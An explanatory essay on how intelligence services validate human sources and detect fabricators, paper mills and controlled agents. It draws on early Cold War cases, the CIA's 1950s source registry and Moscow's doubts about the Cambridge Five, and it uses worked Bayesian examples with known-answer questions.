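# Validating human intelligence sources and detecting fabricators

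## What is a human source, and in what ways can one be false?

A human source, or asset, is a person who secretly supplies information to an intelligence service. Officers call this work human intelligence, or HUMINT, to distinguish it from technical collection such as intercepted communications and satellite photographs. A case officer recruits, meets and directs the source. Governments use human sources mainly to learn things that another state or group is trying to hide and that technical collection doesn't reveal well, such as a leader's intentions, the purpose of a laboratory or the names of spies in the government's own ministries.

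An intelligence service uses a human source to get information it cannot look up, so it often cannot check his reports when he makes them. Some people have exploited this by inventing reports for money, for asylum or to further a political cause, and others by secretly working for the service they claimed to be betraying. Intelligence services therefore try to establish a source's bona fides, or good faith, which means confirming that he is who he says he is, has the access he claims and is not working for someone else. Asset validation is the continuing work of testing these points and the source's honesty.

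The vocabulary varies between agencies. Moses (1983) explains in *The Clandestine Service of the Central Intelligence Agency* that the FBI calls its own staff "agents", while the CIA keeps the word for sources who have passed some testing and accepted a continuing relationship, usually with a contract and pay. People who have not reached that status are "contacts", and some sources are "unwitting", meaning they do not know that their information is going to the CIA. Every source begins as "untested". Once he has supplied good information for a while, reports may describe him as "tested" or "reliable" to readers who have never met him.

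### From sub-source to analyst

An invented example shows how a source's information usually reaches political leaders. A driver at a fuel depot mentions to his cousin, a clerk in the transport ministry, that tankers have been going to a missile base at night. The clerk is the source. The driver, who gave him the information, is a sub-source. Nobody in the intelligence service has met the driver, and he may not know that his remark will go any further. Three weeks later the clerk tells his case officer, who questions him, takes notes and writes up the meeting. A reports officer then decides whether the information is worth distributing, removes anything that could identify the clerk, adds a line or two about his access and record, and issues the report. An analyst at headquarters, who has not met the clerk, reads it beside intercepts, photographs and other people's reports, and writes an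 assessment for ministers or the president.

Moses calls the document that reaches the analyst a raw report. It omits the source's identity but gives some idea of his access and reliability, and it keeps any comments strictly separate from the information itself. The report withholds his identity because an exposed source, Moses notes, may lose his reputation, livelihood or even life, and every additional reader who knows his name adds to the danger.

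Analysts have to judge a source they don't know from a very short description. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), from an official inquiry into what American intelligence got wrong about Iraq's weapons, cites a CIA report on an alleged uranium deal that described its source as "a contact with excellent access who does not have an established reporting record". This gave readers little way to tell that the contact was Joseph Wilson, a former American ambassador. The Commission also found that analysts usually could not tell from the text of CIA reports whether a series of them came from several people or from one person repeating himself.

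Jehl (2004) reported in *Stung by Exiles' Role, C.I.A. Orders a Shift in Procedures* that an internal CIA review had already found single sources described in several different ways, so that an analyst might count one person twice. The review also found sources labelled reliable whose information came from a sub-source the agency knew little about. Officials told Jehl that Defense Intelligence Agency reports from certain Iraqi defectors had followed standard practice in leaving out the defectors' link to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile organisation that was openly promoting an American invasion. In February 2004 the CIA ordered its operations officers to tell analysts more about sources' identities and possible motives, and that September it introduced fuller source descriptions. *Continuous Learning in the DI* (2004), a CIA review of analysts' working methods, lists explaining the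 quality of sources among the requirements for all the agency's analysis.

When a foreign service runs the source itself, the information passes through more intermediaries, and it becomes less clear who is responsible for testing the source. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* that German intelligence handled Curveball, the Iraqi defector behind much of the American case on biological weapons, and passed his information to the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to the WMD Commission, that agency's collectors regarded themselves as mere "conduits".

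### Five separate questions

To call a source good or bad is to run together at least five questions:

- Is he who he says he is?
- Does he have the access he claims?
- Does he report honestly?
- Does someone else direct him?
- Is this particular report true?

The answers can differ for the same source, as four invented examples show. A colonel walks into an embassy with genuine papers, and an old classmate confirms his identity, but he lies about his access. He commands a supply unit and has only heard talk about the air-defence plan in the officers' mess, though he claims to have read it. An engineer at a weapons plant has the access she claims and honestly repeats, word for word, what her department head told the staff about next year's production, but her report is false because the department head was boasting. A journalist with no contacts in the cabinet makes up and sells a story that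 the finance minister is about to resign, and the story turns out to be true. A naval attaché hands over genuine, accurate documents every month, but his own country's counterintelligence service selects them for him.

Each question calls for its own checks. A technical examination of a man's documents helps test his identity. The CIA's *Field Double Agent Guide* (1960), a manual for case officers abroad, suggests several quick checks for whether someone else is directing him. The officer should trace a newly arrived agent's friends and relatives in the area, since a planted agent may have orders to contact one with intelligence ties. He should listen for phrases that reveal clandestine training the agent has not mentioned. He should also ask about arrests, because a quick release after an arrest in hostile territory may mean that the agent agreed to work for his captors. Passing all of these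 checks would not show that the agent's reports were true.

It may be harder to find out why an agent has come forward than to establish who he is and which service he represents, according to Begoum's *Observations on the Double Agent*, an article the CIA declassified in 1994. The interviewing officer has only the reasons the agent gives and his own inferences from the agent's story and behaviour, and the two may differ.

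### Four kinds of source

Sorted by their answers to the five questions, sources fall into four kinds.

| Kind of source | Is who he says? | Has the access he claims? | Reports honestly? | Does someone else direct him? | Is the report true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and right | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Honest and mistaken | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fabricator | Perhaps | Seldom | No | No adversary service does | Now and then, by luck or from the newspapers |
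| Controlled source | Usually | Usually | No, unless he is unwitting | Yes, an adversary service | Often |

A source can be honest, highly placed and still wrong. According to the WMD Commission, Saddam Hussein destroyed Iraq's stocks of banned weapons in 1991 and told only a handful of senior officials about the decision. When he told his senior military officers in December 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons, they were surprised, and many commanders evidently continued to believe that some remained. If a foreign service had recruited one of those officers a year earlier, he would have been an honest source with excellent access, and he would probably have reported that the weapons existed.

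A fabricator invents reports and works only for himself. The CIA distinguishes him from a double agent by whom he serves. The CIA's 1960 guide and Begoum's article define a double agent in almost the same way, as someone who engages in clandestine activity for two services and provides information about one to the other, or about each to the other. He also withholds significant information from one of them, either on the other's instructions or because the other is manipulating him without his knowledge (Begoum calls this unwitting kind extremely rare). The withholding is essential because an agent who tells both sides everything he knows is, according to the guide, only an unauthorised channel to the enemy. "Peddlers, fabricators, and others" who work only for themselves are not double agents because they are not agents at all.

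A double agent is one kind of controlled source, a source whose reporting an adversary service directs. Another is the dangle, a person whom a service sends to be recruited by its opponent. A dangle may volunteer. In a subtler version that Begoum calls the stake-out, a service works out which citizens its opponent would most like to recruit, recruits them itself, and waits for the opponent to approach them. According to the 1960 guide, such provocations were the least common origin of the CIA's double-agent cases, while more than half began with volunteers, who as a class had also proved the most rewarding. These figures may understate provocations because they can include only those the CIA had recognised, and the Cuban double agents who came to light in 1987 had gone unrecognised for years.

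The practical difference between a fabricator and a controlled source is the material each can draw on. A fabricator works from newspapers, gossip and imagination, so his inventions are liable to contradict the facts. A controlled source can be supplied from a government's files. Begoum writes that the Soviet services would sacrifice information valuable enough to persuade an opponent that an important double agent was genuine. Even when a man walks in and reveals something so sensitive that it seems no service would give it away merely to establish him, Begoum allows that he may be telling the truth or may be a provocation.

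Some cases are harder to classify. Defense Intelligence Agency officers found inconsistencies in one Iraqi defector's account and concluded, Jehl reported, that the Iraqi National Congress had coached him. The group directing what he said was therefore a political movement promoting a war, not a hostile intelligence service. The agency classed him as a fabricator, which fits the CIA's distinction reasonably well, though he was hardly working for himself alone.

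### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

Evidence about a source seldom settles the matter, and officers need some way to decide how far each new piece should move them. Bayesian updating is a rule for this. It begins with the prior odds, which compare the probability of one explanation with that of its rival before the new evidence arrives. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if one explanation is true than if its rival is. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, the comparison after the evidence:

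posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an officer puts the odds that a new source is honest rather than a fabricator at 1 to 1. The source then correctly predicts that a general will lose his post before the end of the month. The officer estimates that an honest source with this access would get such a prediction right 80 per cent of the time, and that a fabricator who follows the newspapers closely would get it right 20 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4, so the posterior odds are 4 to 1 and the probability that the source is honest is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. In a real case both percentages would be rough judgements, but the officer has to estimate how likely a fabricator was to be right as well as how likely an honest source was.

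The prior odds come from what the service knew beforehand, including how the agent arrived. The CIA's 1960 guide rates the agency's chances of gaining the upper hand in a double-agent operation as best when the agent served the CIA first, better than average with a volunteer who came forward promptly and passed testing, and poor with a detected enemy agent who was forced to change sides.

A strong prior can outweigh much contrary evidence. After the 2003 invasion, American interrogators gave polygraph tests to captured Iraqi officials who denied that there were any banned weapons. Even when the prisoners passed, a senior intelligence official told Jehl, "our first response was to say, wow, they really are good at deception". If the interrogators had put the odds of a truthful denial at 1 to 20, and a truthful prisoner was four times as likely to pass as a lying one, the posterior odds would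 be 1 to 5, a probability of about 0.17. On those numbers, continued disbelief would have been reasonable. Treating a pass as a further sign of deceit would not, because a pass should have moved them at least a little towards belief if the polygraph had any value.

The ratio also depends on which explanations the officer is comparing. A source controlled by an adversary could learn of the general's dismissal from the service that directs him, and would predict it correctly perhaps as often as an honest source, 80 per cent of the time. The ratio between those two explanations is then 1, so the correct prediction does not help the officer tell them apart. If he starts with all three explanations equally probable, the prediction raises the probability that the source is controlled from 33 per cent to about 44, raises the probability that he is honest by the same amount, and lowers the probability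 that he is a fabricator to about 11.

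## How did paid sources come to invent so much early Cold War intelligence?

At the end of the Second World War, the United States had to shift its intelligence effort from Germany and Japan to the Soviet Union and the Eastern European states under Soviet control. Its clandestine services were mostly new, while the Soviet services had decades of practice in catching spies. People who had fled west seemed to offer a way around this disadvantage. Stout (2007) explains in Johnson's *Handbook of Intelligence Studies* that some had useful information themselves, others said that friends still at home could supply more, and former intelligence officers from fallen regimes offered whole networks of agents. American, British and French services all bought information from these sources.

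The Americans had plenty of money to spend. *Could He Not Be Brought to This Country and Used?*, a draft internal CIA history, describes how the Office of Policy Coordination, the branch that ran covert operations, grew from about thirty people in Germany in 1948 to 253 within two years. They worked on 62 projects and competed with other American agencies for many of the same agents. Gordon Stewart, who headed the CIA's intelligence collectors in Germany, remembered the result as "too much money and too many people".

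Bohumil Svoboda, a Czech mining engineer who escaped in 1948, found that invented reports sold easily. In August 1950 he supplied the text of a treaty that gave the Soviet Union the rights to Czechoslovakia's uranium for fifteen years. He supplied 76 more reports over the next two months. He claimed sources in two Czechoslovak ministries, the Soviet atomic institute, Marshal Zhukov's staff, the Soviet interior ministry and three satellite armies, and later reported on a Chinese plan to invade Formosa. The FBI reported his confession in September 1952. Svoboda had taken the names in his reports from acquaintances and newspapers, and he wanted money to leave a crowded camp for displaced persons. A refugee engineer was very unlikely to have the access he claimed, and American officers could have questioned it without knowing anything about uranium.

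American intelligence had made the same mistake during the war. In 1944 and 1945 the Office of Strategic Services, a predecessor of the CIA, bought what it took to be inside accounts of Vatican diplomacy and code-named them VESSEL. Virgilio Scattolini, a journalist in Rome, had made them up, and some of them reached President Roosevelt. One report described a meeting between the Japanese envoy to the Vatican and Myron Taylor, Roosevelt's representative to the Pope. Taylor replied that he had held no such meeting. Scattolini had carelessly invented a meeting that the Americans could check by asking Taylor, but they could not check a report of a conversation in a Budapest ministry this way.

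### From exile network to paper mill

Svoboda worked alone, but the larger suppliers were organisations. A late-1950s article in the CIA's classified journal, signed "Arness" and quoted by Stout, distinguished fabricators from paper mills. It counted people who merely inflated published news as fabricators too. It described paper mills as sources "whose chief aim is the maximum dissemination of their product", usually to promote an émigré cause and finance an émigré organisation at the same time. Their reports mixed valid information with published material, propaganda and invention, and came in such bulk, and from such obscure origins, that analysts often could not evaluate them.

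Some of these suppliers had started with real agents, because exile groups had contacts at home. But the groups and their Western customers used these contacts hastily and with poor security. By about 1950, according to Arness, the communist security services had found most of them and had either destroyed the networks or begun to use them. The exile leaders still had staff to feed, and some had grown used to living well. They also had a political reason to keep reporting. Many could expect to return to power only after the West had won a war against the Soviet bloc, and alarming intelligence might make Western governments more hostile to the bloc.

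Some exile leaders may not have known that their agents had changed sides. A group could therefore pass on its own inventions together with material that an adversary service had prepared, and its customers would have to detect both kinds of falsehood in the same batch of reports.

A customer who doubted a report could look for a second one that agreed with it, but the same mill might have supplied both. Suppose an exile group in Salzburg tells a US Army officer that a Soviet division has moved into western Hungary. A week later the group's man in Paris sells the story to French intelligence in different words, and a third member offers it to the CIA in Vienna as news from his brother-in-law. Because the reports omit their sources' identities, an analyst in Washington seems to have three sources for the division's move, although the second and third reports add almost nothing to the first.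 In 2004 some American intelligence officials told a reporter that the Iraqi National Congress seemed to have used a similar tactic, feeding information to at least eight foreign services so that they would confirm one another.

Arness estimated that fabricators and paper mills produced "more than half" of the material received on several of the countries of greatest interest. This is one insider's estimate, and the share of false material may have been lower because the mills mixed some truth into what they sold. Richard Helms, who later directed the CIA, judged that as late as 1951 a third of the agency's operational effort in Austria went into dealing with fabricators, and that this delayed the development of better methods.

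By then the CIA had begun to study the problem as a whole, and in February 1952 it completed *Paper Mills and Fabrication*, an internal study covering the Hungarian veterans' organisation described below, among others. FOIA Research's *Paper Mills and Fabrication* (2018), a catalogue entry for the study, links it to the exiled politicians Vladko Maček, a Croat, and Miha Krek, a Slovene.

Not all historians accept that émigré reporting was mostly worthless. In *Their Need Was Great*, Cacciatore (2018) studied operations with White Russian and Ukrainian exiles, mainly from CIA records released in 2007. He argues that they produced a significant amount of intelligence and that policymakers valued it. His cases usefully qualify the Hungarian and Czech ones, because an exile group could be ill-suited to starting an uprising and still report honestly on what its members saw. But policymakers' approval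 is weak evidence that a report was true, since the paper mills' customers were also satisfied enough to keep paying. Cacciatore himself says that tracing the exact sources of the intelligence that reached American policymakers is almost impossible, and without that it is difficult to say how much of what they valued came from reliable agents.

### The Association of Hungarian Veterans

The Magyar Harcosok Bajtársi Közössége (MHBK), or Association of Hungarian Veterans, began as a genuine underground organisation. General András Zákó, the last wartime head of Hungarian military intelligence, and his assistant, Captain Miklós Korponay, founded its forerunner, Kopjás (Pikemen), in the last months of the war. They drew on paratroopers and members of the fascist Arrow Cross party. Some 1,500 to 2,000 officers and warrant officers pledged to commit sabotage and gather intelligence against the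 Soviet invaders. The war ended so quickly that the group became a network left behind in occupied territory.

Stout gives two accounts of what Zákó did next. In one, he gathered Hungarian soldiers in the Austrian Tyrol, returned to Hungary disguised as a priest, probably in late 1946, and spent fifteen months reviving the network. In the other, the US Army interned him and sent him back to Hungary as a war criminal, but he escaped on the way and worked on farms in the Soviet zone of Austria under a false name until 1947. A buyer had good reason to find out which was true, because if Zákó had spent that time on farms, he could offer only wartime acquaintances rather than agents he had recently met.

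The organisation did have members inside Hungary, and the Hungarian authorities interned and prosecuted many of them between 1948 and 1950. In May 1950 the US Army's Counter Intelligence Corps reported an attempt to abduct Zákó and the death of a man named Attila Kovács. The arrests and the attempted abduction suggest that the communist services regarded the MHBK as a real opponent. They are poor evidence for the quality of its later reports, because every arrest removed someone who might have supplied genuine information.

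*Early Cold War intelligence paper mills* (2024), an article in *Cold War History*, concludes that the MHBK became a paper mill. Attempts at transatlantic cooperation with it and similar groups failed because the groups lost most of their good sources and communist security services penetrated them. By the mid-1950s American intelligence had cut the groups off and taken over the good sources that remained. So some of the MHBK's sources had been valuable, and a service that treated every report from the group as invented would have lost them.

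American intelligence also subsidised a second Hungarian network, the Magyar Közösség, or Hungarian Community. It had started as a wartime anti-Nazi organisation, drawn mainly from civilian officials, and the deposed prime minister Ferenc Nagy later ran it from the United States. Communist penetration of this network was probably even worse. In May 1951 Tibor Eckhardt, another Hungarian exile politician, warned in a memorandum that the network was insecure. Eckhardt was working with the Pond, a small American intelligence organisation that ran its own agents. His warning may well have been right, but an officer reading it had to bear in mind that exiles had an interest in discrediting one another's networks.

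### The agencies try to share their files

Agencies sometimes took the side of their suppliers. Peter Sichel, who headed the CIA's base in Berlin, told Stout that the CIA once discovered that the Army was buying from a "fabrication network" and forced it to stop. The Army's intelligence chief in Berlin was so angry that he reported Sichel as a suspected Soviet agent to the FBI, which investigated and found nothing.

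After a meeting on 27 March 1952 of the Intelligence Advisory Committee, which consisted of the heads of the intelligence agencies and was chaired by the Director of Central Intelligence, a subcommittee began to look for a way to stop paper mills. Meanwhile, the CIA was writing its own rules. Its offices agreed on a draft regulation on 5 June, according to the CIA's *Paper Mills, Fabrications, and Source Control* (1952), a covering memorandum dated 11 June. The CIA's *Interagency Source Registry* (1957), a declassified file, contains the plans for all the agencies, from the first proposal to the last draft.

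The committee approved the first set of procedures on 24 July 1952. Each agency would send the CIA descriptions of its foreign sources, and the CIA would check them against its central registry. If a source was a known fabricator, the CIA would tell the agency what it knew and send a summary to the others. If he was only a suspect, the CIA would investigate with the agency that used him, in the field if necessary. If a proven fabricator might go on selling, the CIA would circulate a report "burning" him (now called a burn notice) to American agencies and, where needed, to friendly foreign services.

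The form that went with these procedures had spaces for the source's aliases, scars, teeth, motives and pay, and for how and from whom he got his information. The agency was to attach a photograph, fingerprints and a sample of his handwriting in every language he knew. One agency could also ask another for everything it had on a source when a policy decision might rest on his report, or when his report on a critical subject clearly conflicted with the requesting agency's files. The FBI secured an exemption from submitting identities, on the ground that its sources were "of concern solely to this agency".

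By February 1953 a working group from the CIA, the State Department, the three armed services and the FBI had agreed on terms of reference. No more than four CIA employees would run the register at first, and nobody else could enter the place where they kept it. Each agency would name one member and one alternate, and only they would see the data. The terms moved responsibility for investigating a suspect source from the CIA to the agency that controlled him, which had the most to lose if he proved false.

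The most useful proposal was that an agency dropping a fabricator should issue a "drop memorandum", with a list of all the distributed reports that rested on his information. The group preferred "drop" to "burn" because officers already spoke of burning papers when they destroyed them. The list would give each report's serial number, date, subject and countries, so that an analyst could go back through his files and reconsider any conclusion that depended on the man. The agencies did not approve the terms, and the CIA's later account gives no reason.

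The CIA tried again in January 1957 with a plan that required the agencies to disclose much less and let the agency employing a source keep his name to itself. When the committee discussed the plan on 15 January, the representatives of the FBI, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Joint Staff said they did not expect to take an active part. General Millard Lewis of the Air Force questioned the title, "source control", and asked how far the rules should prescribe what an agency must do after a warning. A revised draft in April called the system a register and left more to each agency's discretion. The CIA's *Minutes of Meeting Held in IAC Conference Room* (1957) show that the committee approved it on 14 May.

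| | July 1952 | February 1953 | April 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agencies send | Copies of their source descriptions | Essential identifying data | Date and place of birth, country of operation, status, file number |
| Who investigates a suspect source | The CIA, with the agency using him | The agency using him | No separate investigation by the CIA |
| Warning about a fabricator | "Burning" report | Drop memorandum | "Burning" report |
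| List of his earlier reports | No | Yes | No |
| Outcome | Approved | Not approved | Approved in May 1957 |

The 1957 procedures also left out the 1952 rule that let one agency ask another for its full details on a source when important decisions might depend on him. Case officers could therefore check the register for warnings before hiring someone, but analysts gained no new way to judge the reports they already had.

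### What a match could catch

In the version the committee approved, an agency filled in a form in five copies. It kept the two that carried the source's name and sent the other three to the register, where staff compared his date and place of birth with the existing entries. If they found no match, they telephoned the agency and stamped the form "Recorded". If they found one, they told both agencies, which had to work out from their own files whether they were dealing with the same man. When an agency later dropped a source, it reported the reason by code number. In January the drafters had given paper-mill activity and fabrication separate codes, but in April they merged them into code 3, "Paper Mill and Fabricator". Other codes covered ineptitude, black-marketeering and death.

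This would catch a man who sold to the Army under one name and to the CIA under another, as long as he gave both the same birthday. It would also catch a fabricator who applied to the Air Force in Munich after the Navy had dismissed him in Trieste. The Air Force could still hire him, but it had to read the information against him and then submit a new form listing him as active. The agencies were also to register sub-sources, which might have exposed several exile groups that were all relying on the same clerk in Budapest. But a paper mill had good reason not to name its sub-sources, and it could invent birthdays for any that did not exist.

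Checking the register would not catch a first-time fabricator. If it had existed in August 1950, it would have contained nothing against Svoboda unless he had already deceived another agency. An officer could still learn a little from a clean result. Suppose American agencies had already denounced 40 per cent of the fabricators looking for a buyer, and that honest sources never matched a fabricator's entry. A clean result would then be certain for an honest source and 60 per cent likely for a fabricator, a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. An officer who had thought the source equally likely to be honest or a fabricator would raise the probability that he was honest from 50 to about 63 per cent.

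A clean check against a register of known fabricators would barely help distinguish an honest source from a controlled one, since an adversary service would normally choose someone with no record of deceiving the Americans. A controlled source may also deliver good information, which gives nobody a reason to denounce him. Such a register would have contained nothing against Anton Turkul, a White Russian general who headed a wartime spy ring in Sofia, Budapest and Rome that gave the Germans daily military intelligence on the Red Army. According to Cacciatore, a postwar Anglo-American investigation concluded that reports so reliable and so quickly delivered could only have come from the Soviets themselves.

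It is uncertain how much the agencies used the register after May 1957. The working group's 1953 papers mention four CIA employees "who actually operate" a source register, so the CIA was already running something similar by then. The article on the MHBK lists the register among American intelligence's measures against paper mills. But neither the CIA file nor the committee's minutes show how many sources the agencies went on to register, or whether a matching birthday ever exposed a fabricator.

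Burn notices stayed in use, though in 2002 American intelligence missed one on an Iraqi defector. The CIA also issued one against Manucher Ghorbanifar, an Iranian middleman in the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, in which American officials secretly sold arms to Iran. In the early 2000s an Iranian exile in Paris known as "Ali" offered the CIA alarming reports about Iranian terrorism and nuclear weapons through Congressman Curt Weldon. According to Stout, the agency's former chief in Paris complained that Ali would give no sign that he had access to informed people in Iran, and that nothing he predicted had come true. Ali's open connection with Ghorbanifar also worried the agency, and it turned Ali down. Ali later told a magazine that much of his information did come from Ghorbanifar, which a check of Ali's own date and place of birth would not have revealed. He said Ghorbanifar had used him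 to pass it on "because I know he has problems in Washington".

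## What does it show when a source answers questions whose answers are already known?

A source with no record against him may still be inventing, but an officer who can't check his reports can at least ask him about things the service already knows. Dylan, Gioe and Goodman (2020) write in *The CIA's Counter-Intelligence Conundrum* that services often rely on this very simple principle to establish authenticity, beginning with what they already know about the subject and can therefore check.

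A known-answer question is one whose answer the questioner already has. *FM 2-22.3 Human Intelligence Collector Operations* (2006), the US Army's manual for soldiers who question prisoners and other human sources, calls it a control question. The questioner should base such questions on information that other sources have recently confirmed and that is unlikely to have changed, and scatter them throughout the session. He can also ask about subjects that don't interest him, to hide what he wants to know, give himself time to think, and interrupt the concentration of a source who is lying.

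Take the clerk in the transport ministry who heard about tankers going to a missile base. Suppose the service already knows from satellite photographs which depot got a new rail line in the spring, and a retired official has told it who signs the freight orders when the head of the division is away. The case officer asks about both between a question on the clerk's family and one on the tankers, and later checks the answers against the file. He shouldn't ask, "Did the northern depot get a new rail line?" The manual warns against such leading questions because they require a liar to supply very little, and because a source who is frightened or hoping for a reward tends to say what he thinks the questioner wants to hear. On technical subjects, the officer should prepare his questions in advance and, in many cases, have an expert sit in.

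If the clerk names the wrong depot, he may be lying. The manual lists four other possibilities:

- He misunderstood the question.
- He made something up to please the questioner or to earn a promised reward.
- He answered truthfully, but his information was wrong or out of date.
- He was right, and the information behind the question is no longer true.

Fabricators invent information for a reward, so it is odd to list this as an alternative to lying. The other three explanations are innocent, and the officer has to ask more questions to find out which of the four is correct.

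### Ten correct answers

Suppose that a source with real access answers each known-answer question correctly with probability 0.9, since honest people forget things too. A fabricator who can only guess between two plausible answers is right with probability 0.5. One correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8, which is weak evidence. But if the answers are independent, so that getting one right makes neither man more likely to get the next one right, the ratios multiply. Ten correct answers give

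(0.9 / 0.5)¹⁰ = 1.8¹⁰ ≈ 357

An officer who first thought that one in five such sources had real access (odds of 1 to 4) would end with odds of about 89 to 1, or a probability of nearly 99 per cent.

A fabricator who has read the press carefully might have a 0.8 chance of answering each of the same questions correctly. The ratio for ten correct answers would then be (0.9 / 0.8)¹⁰, or about 3.2, and the same officer would end at about 45 per cent. The source's answers are the same in both cases, and only the officer's estimate of what a fabricator could know has changed. That estimate is hard to make because it depends on everything the source has read and everyone he has talked to.

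Each wrong answer multiplies the odds that the source is genuine rather than a guesser by 0.2 (0.1 / 0.5), and the odds that the source is genuine rather than a newspaper reader by 0.5 (0.1 / 0.2).

| Correct answers out of ten | Real access against a guesser | Real access against a newspaper reader |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 357 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 40 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 4.4 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 0.49 | 0.29 |

A figure below 1 is evidence that the source is a fabricator. Eight correct answers therefore fit an insider better than a guesser, but they fit a newspaper reader best. An officer shouldn't insist on a perfect score, because a source with real access would achieve one only about 35 per cent of the time.

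More questions of the same kind would help only slowly. It would take about fifty correct answers in a row to reach a likelihood ratio of 357 against the newspaper reader, and a source with real access would manage such a run only about once in two hundred attempts. Harder questions work much better, such as which junior official drafts the minister's weekly fuel return. If the real clerk would know this with probability 0.9 and a newspaper reader with probability 0.1, one correct answer gives a ratio of 9, and three correct answers to such questions give 729.

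All of these figures compare a source who has real access with a fabricator who lacks it. They don't help with a controlled source, who may be free to answer every question truthfully. Even against a fabricator, the test depends on four conditions:

- The service's own answers are right.
- The source cannot tell which questions are tests.
- He could not have learned the answers elsewhere.
- The facts tested resemble the facts the service wants to learn from him.

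### What Moscow believed about British spying

During the Second World War, the Soviet Union distrusted some of its best sources, partly because they contradicted something it thought it knew. These sources were the Cambridge Five: Kim Philby, Guy Burgess, Donald Maclean, Anthony Blunt and John Cairncross. According to *The Soviet threat between the wars* by MI5, the British security service, they were possibly the ablest group of foreign agents Soviet intelligence ever recruited. By the end of 1941, Blunt was working in MI5 and Philby in the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), which spied abroad.

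The Moscow Times' *New Book Explodes Philby Myth* says Philby reported that Britain had no agents in the Soviet Union and was not even training anyone to spy on it. His Soviet superiors refused to believe this, and for eighteen months in 1942 and 1943 they thought he was working for the British. The article is based on a book by Genrikh Borovik, a journalist who had read one of the eighteen volumes of Philby's KGB file. A review of the same book in The New York Review of Books also says Moscow took Philby's denial as proof that he was a double agent. According to the review, Moscow concluded in 1944 that all five Cambridge spies were under British control, and an analyst named Elena Modrzhinskaya compiled the dossier against them.

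Some of the Soviet documents have since been published. *TRIPLEX* (West and Tsarev, 2009) includes an April 1943 report by Modrzhinskaya on British intelligence work against the Soviet Union. She wrote that the British material in Soviet hands was "without doubt" only a fraction of what Britain was getting from its agents on Soviet territory. In another report, the NKVD, the Soviet intelligence service of the time, complained that neither Blunt, whom it called TONY, nor any other source had supplied "any serious material" on MI5's operations against Soviet establishments.

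These expectations had some basis. A Soviet citizen visiting the War Office in London had seen a chart that named every engineer in the Soviet trade mission and noted their visits to British firms. Modrzhinskaya could list a British intelligence station in the embassy in the Soviet Union, Polish officers who gave it information, and 89 agents working against the Soviet Union for the British station in Helsinki. If Philby's denial was as absolute as these accounts suggest, it was probably too broad.

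Philby's answer may still have been honest. Much of Modrzhinskaya's evidence dated from 1940 to 1942, and by September 1942 the head of the British station was telling London that he had lost almost all his Polish sources. A list of agents that was accurate in 1941 could have been badly out of date when Moscow used it to judge Philby. Philby may also have left out Polish officers who passed information to the British because he didn't consider them British agents. Moscow could have asked him about either point.

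Moscow's more serious mistake was to take it as fact that the British were doing more spying than its sources reported, and that the sources were hiding the rest. Blunt later admitted passing on every secret that crossed his desk in MI5. If that was even roughly true, the simplest reason he sent so little about operations against Soviet establishments is that he came across little. The reasoning was also somewhat circular. West and Tsarev say that the NKVD's assessments relied largely on material from the Cambridge spies, so analysts were using the spies' own documents to show how much the British were doing, then doubting the spies for not reporting more.

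The disputed answer was one of several reasons for suspicion. According to The New York Review of Books, Moscow also found it incredible that Philby had entered British intelligence so easily and that the British had given critical work to known former Communists. Even the quality of his material made Moscow suspicious. NKVD analysts searched thousands of letters, reports and photographs for signs of an elaborate deception and eventually concluded that the material was authentic.

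A calculation shows how much depended on Moscow's certainty. Suppose it began with even odds that Philby was honest. An honest Philby would report the true position with probability 0.9, and a Philby under British control would deny any spying with probability 0.9 whether or not it was going on. If Moscow was certain that British agents were at work, his denial had a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.9, or nine to one against him. If it was only 60 per cent sure, the chance of a denial from an honest Philby was

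0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42

and the ratio was 0.42 / 0.9, or only about two to one against him. The denial should also have reduced Moscow's confidence that the agents existed, from 60 per cent to about 45. An officer who treats his reference answer as beyond doubt can't learn this from a source, however good the source is.

Experimental psychology offers some reasons why such certainty lasts. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, argues that people tend to fit new information into what they already believe. Intelligence analysts are especially prone to this because their information arrives in small pieces, none of which seems enough to overturn the accepted view. Once they have written down a judgement, they and their organisation also have an interest in keeping it. Heuer concedes that his evidence comes mostly from laboratories and that it is hard to prove that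 such biases caused any particular historical misjudgement. In Moscow, fear may have been at least as important. The New York Review of Books traces the suspicion to Stalin, who had ordered every unit of the service to expose enemies of the people. In its account, the head of the London station spent hours defending his agents to superiors who blamed him for not telling them what they wanted to hear.

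The same fault can spoil an ordinary list of ten questions. If the service has three of the answers wrong, an honest source who knows all ten will score seven, which on the figures above makes him look more like a guesser than an insider. A fabricator who shares the service's mistaken beliefs will score higher than the honest source. If someone in London had invented a large British network in Moscow, he would have given the answer Modrzhinskaya expected.

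### When the source can spot the tests

A source who recognises the test questions can answer those carefully and invent the rest. If ten of forty questions are tests, a fabricator who spots them can answer the ones he knows, say he has to ask his cousin about the rest of the ten, and return a week later with the right answers. His perfect score on the tests would be no evidence about his other thirty answers. An officer can reduce this risk by giving little credit for answers that arrive late.

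An officer can give away which questions are tests by not taking notes when he already has the answer, by interrupting a conversation about missile fuel to ask for the name of a well-known deputy minister, or by looking pleased when the source gets something right.

A source can safely know that the service will check what he says, as long as he does not know which answers it will check. If he believes that any answer might be a test, he has a reason to be careful with all of them. *FM 2-22.3 Human Intelligence Collector Operations* requires the questioner to tell the source at the end of a session that his information will be checked, and to watch his reaction, without offending a source who is cooperating.

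### When the answers are available elsewhere

The calculation for the newspaper reader assumed that he had learned many answers but not all, and that he had learned each one independently. But a fabricator often learns related answers together. Suppose all ten questions concern the names and offices of people in one ministry, and there is a one-in-ten chance that a fabricator has its telephone directory. He answers as well as an insider if he has it and otherwise guesses. His chance of getting all ten right is then about 3.6 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, and the likelihood ratio for a perfect score falls from 357 to just under 10.

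Ten questions that one document can answer test a source little more than a single good question does. An officer would do better to ask about several unrelated things, such as who drafts the fuel return, which staircase the drivers use, and why the canteen closed in March. Newspapers are unlikely to report any of these, and a stranger would have to find out each one separately.

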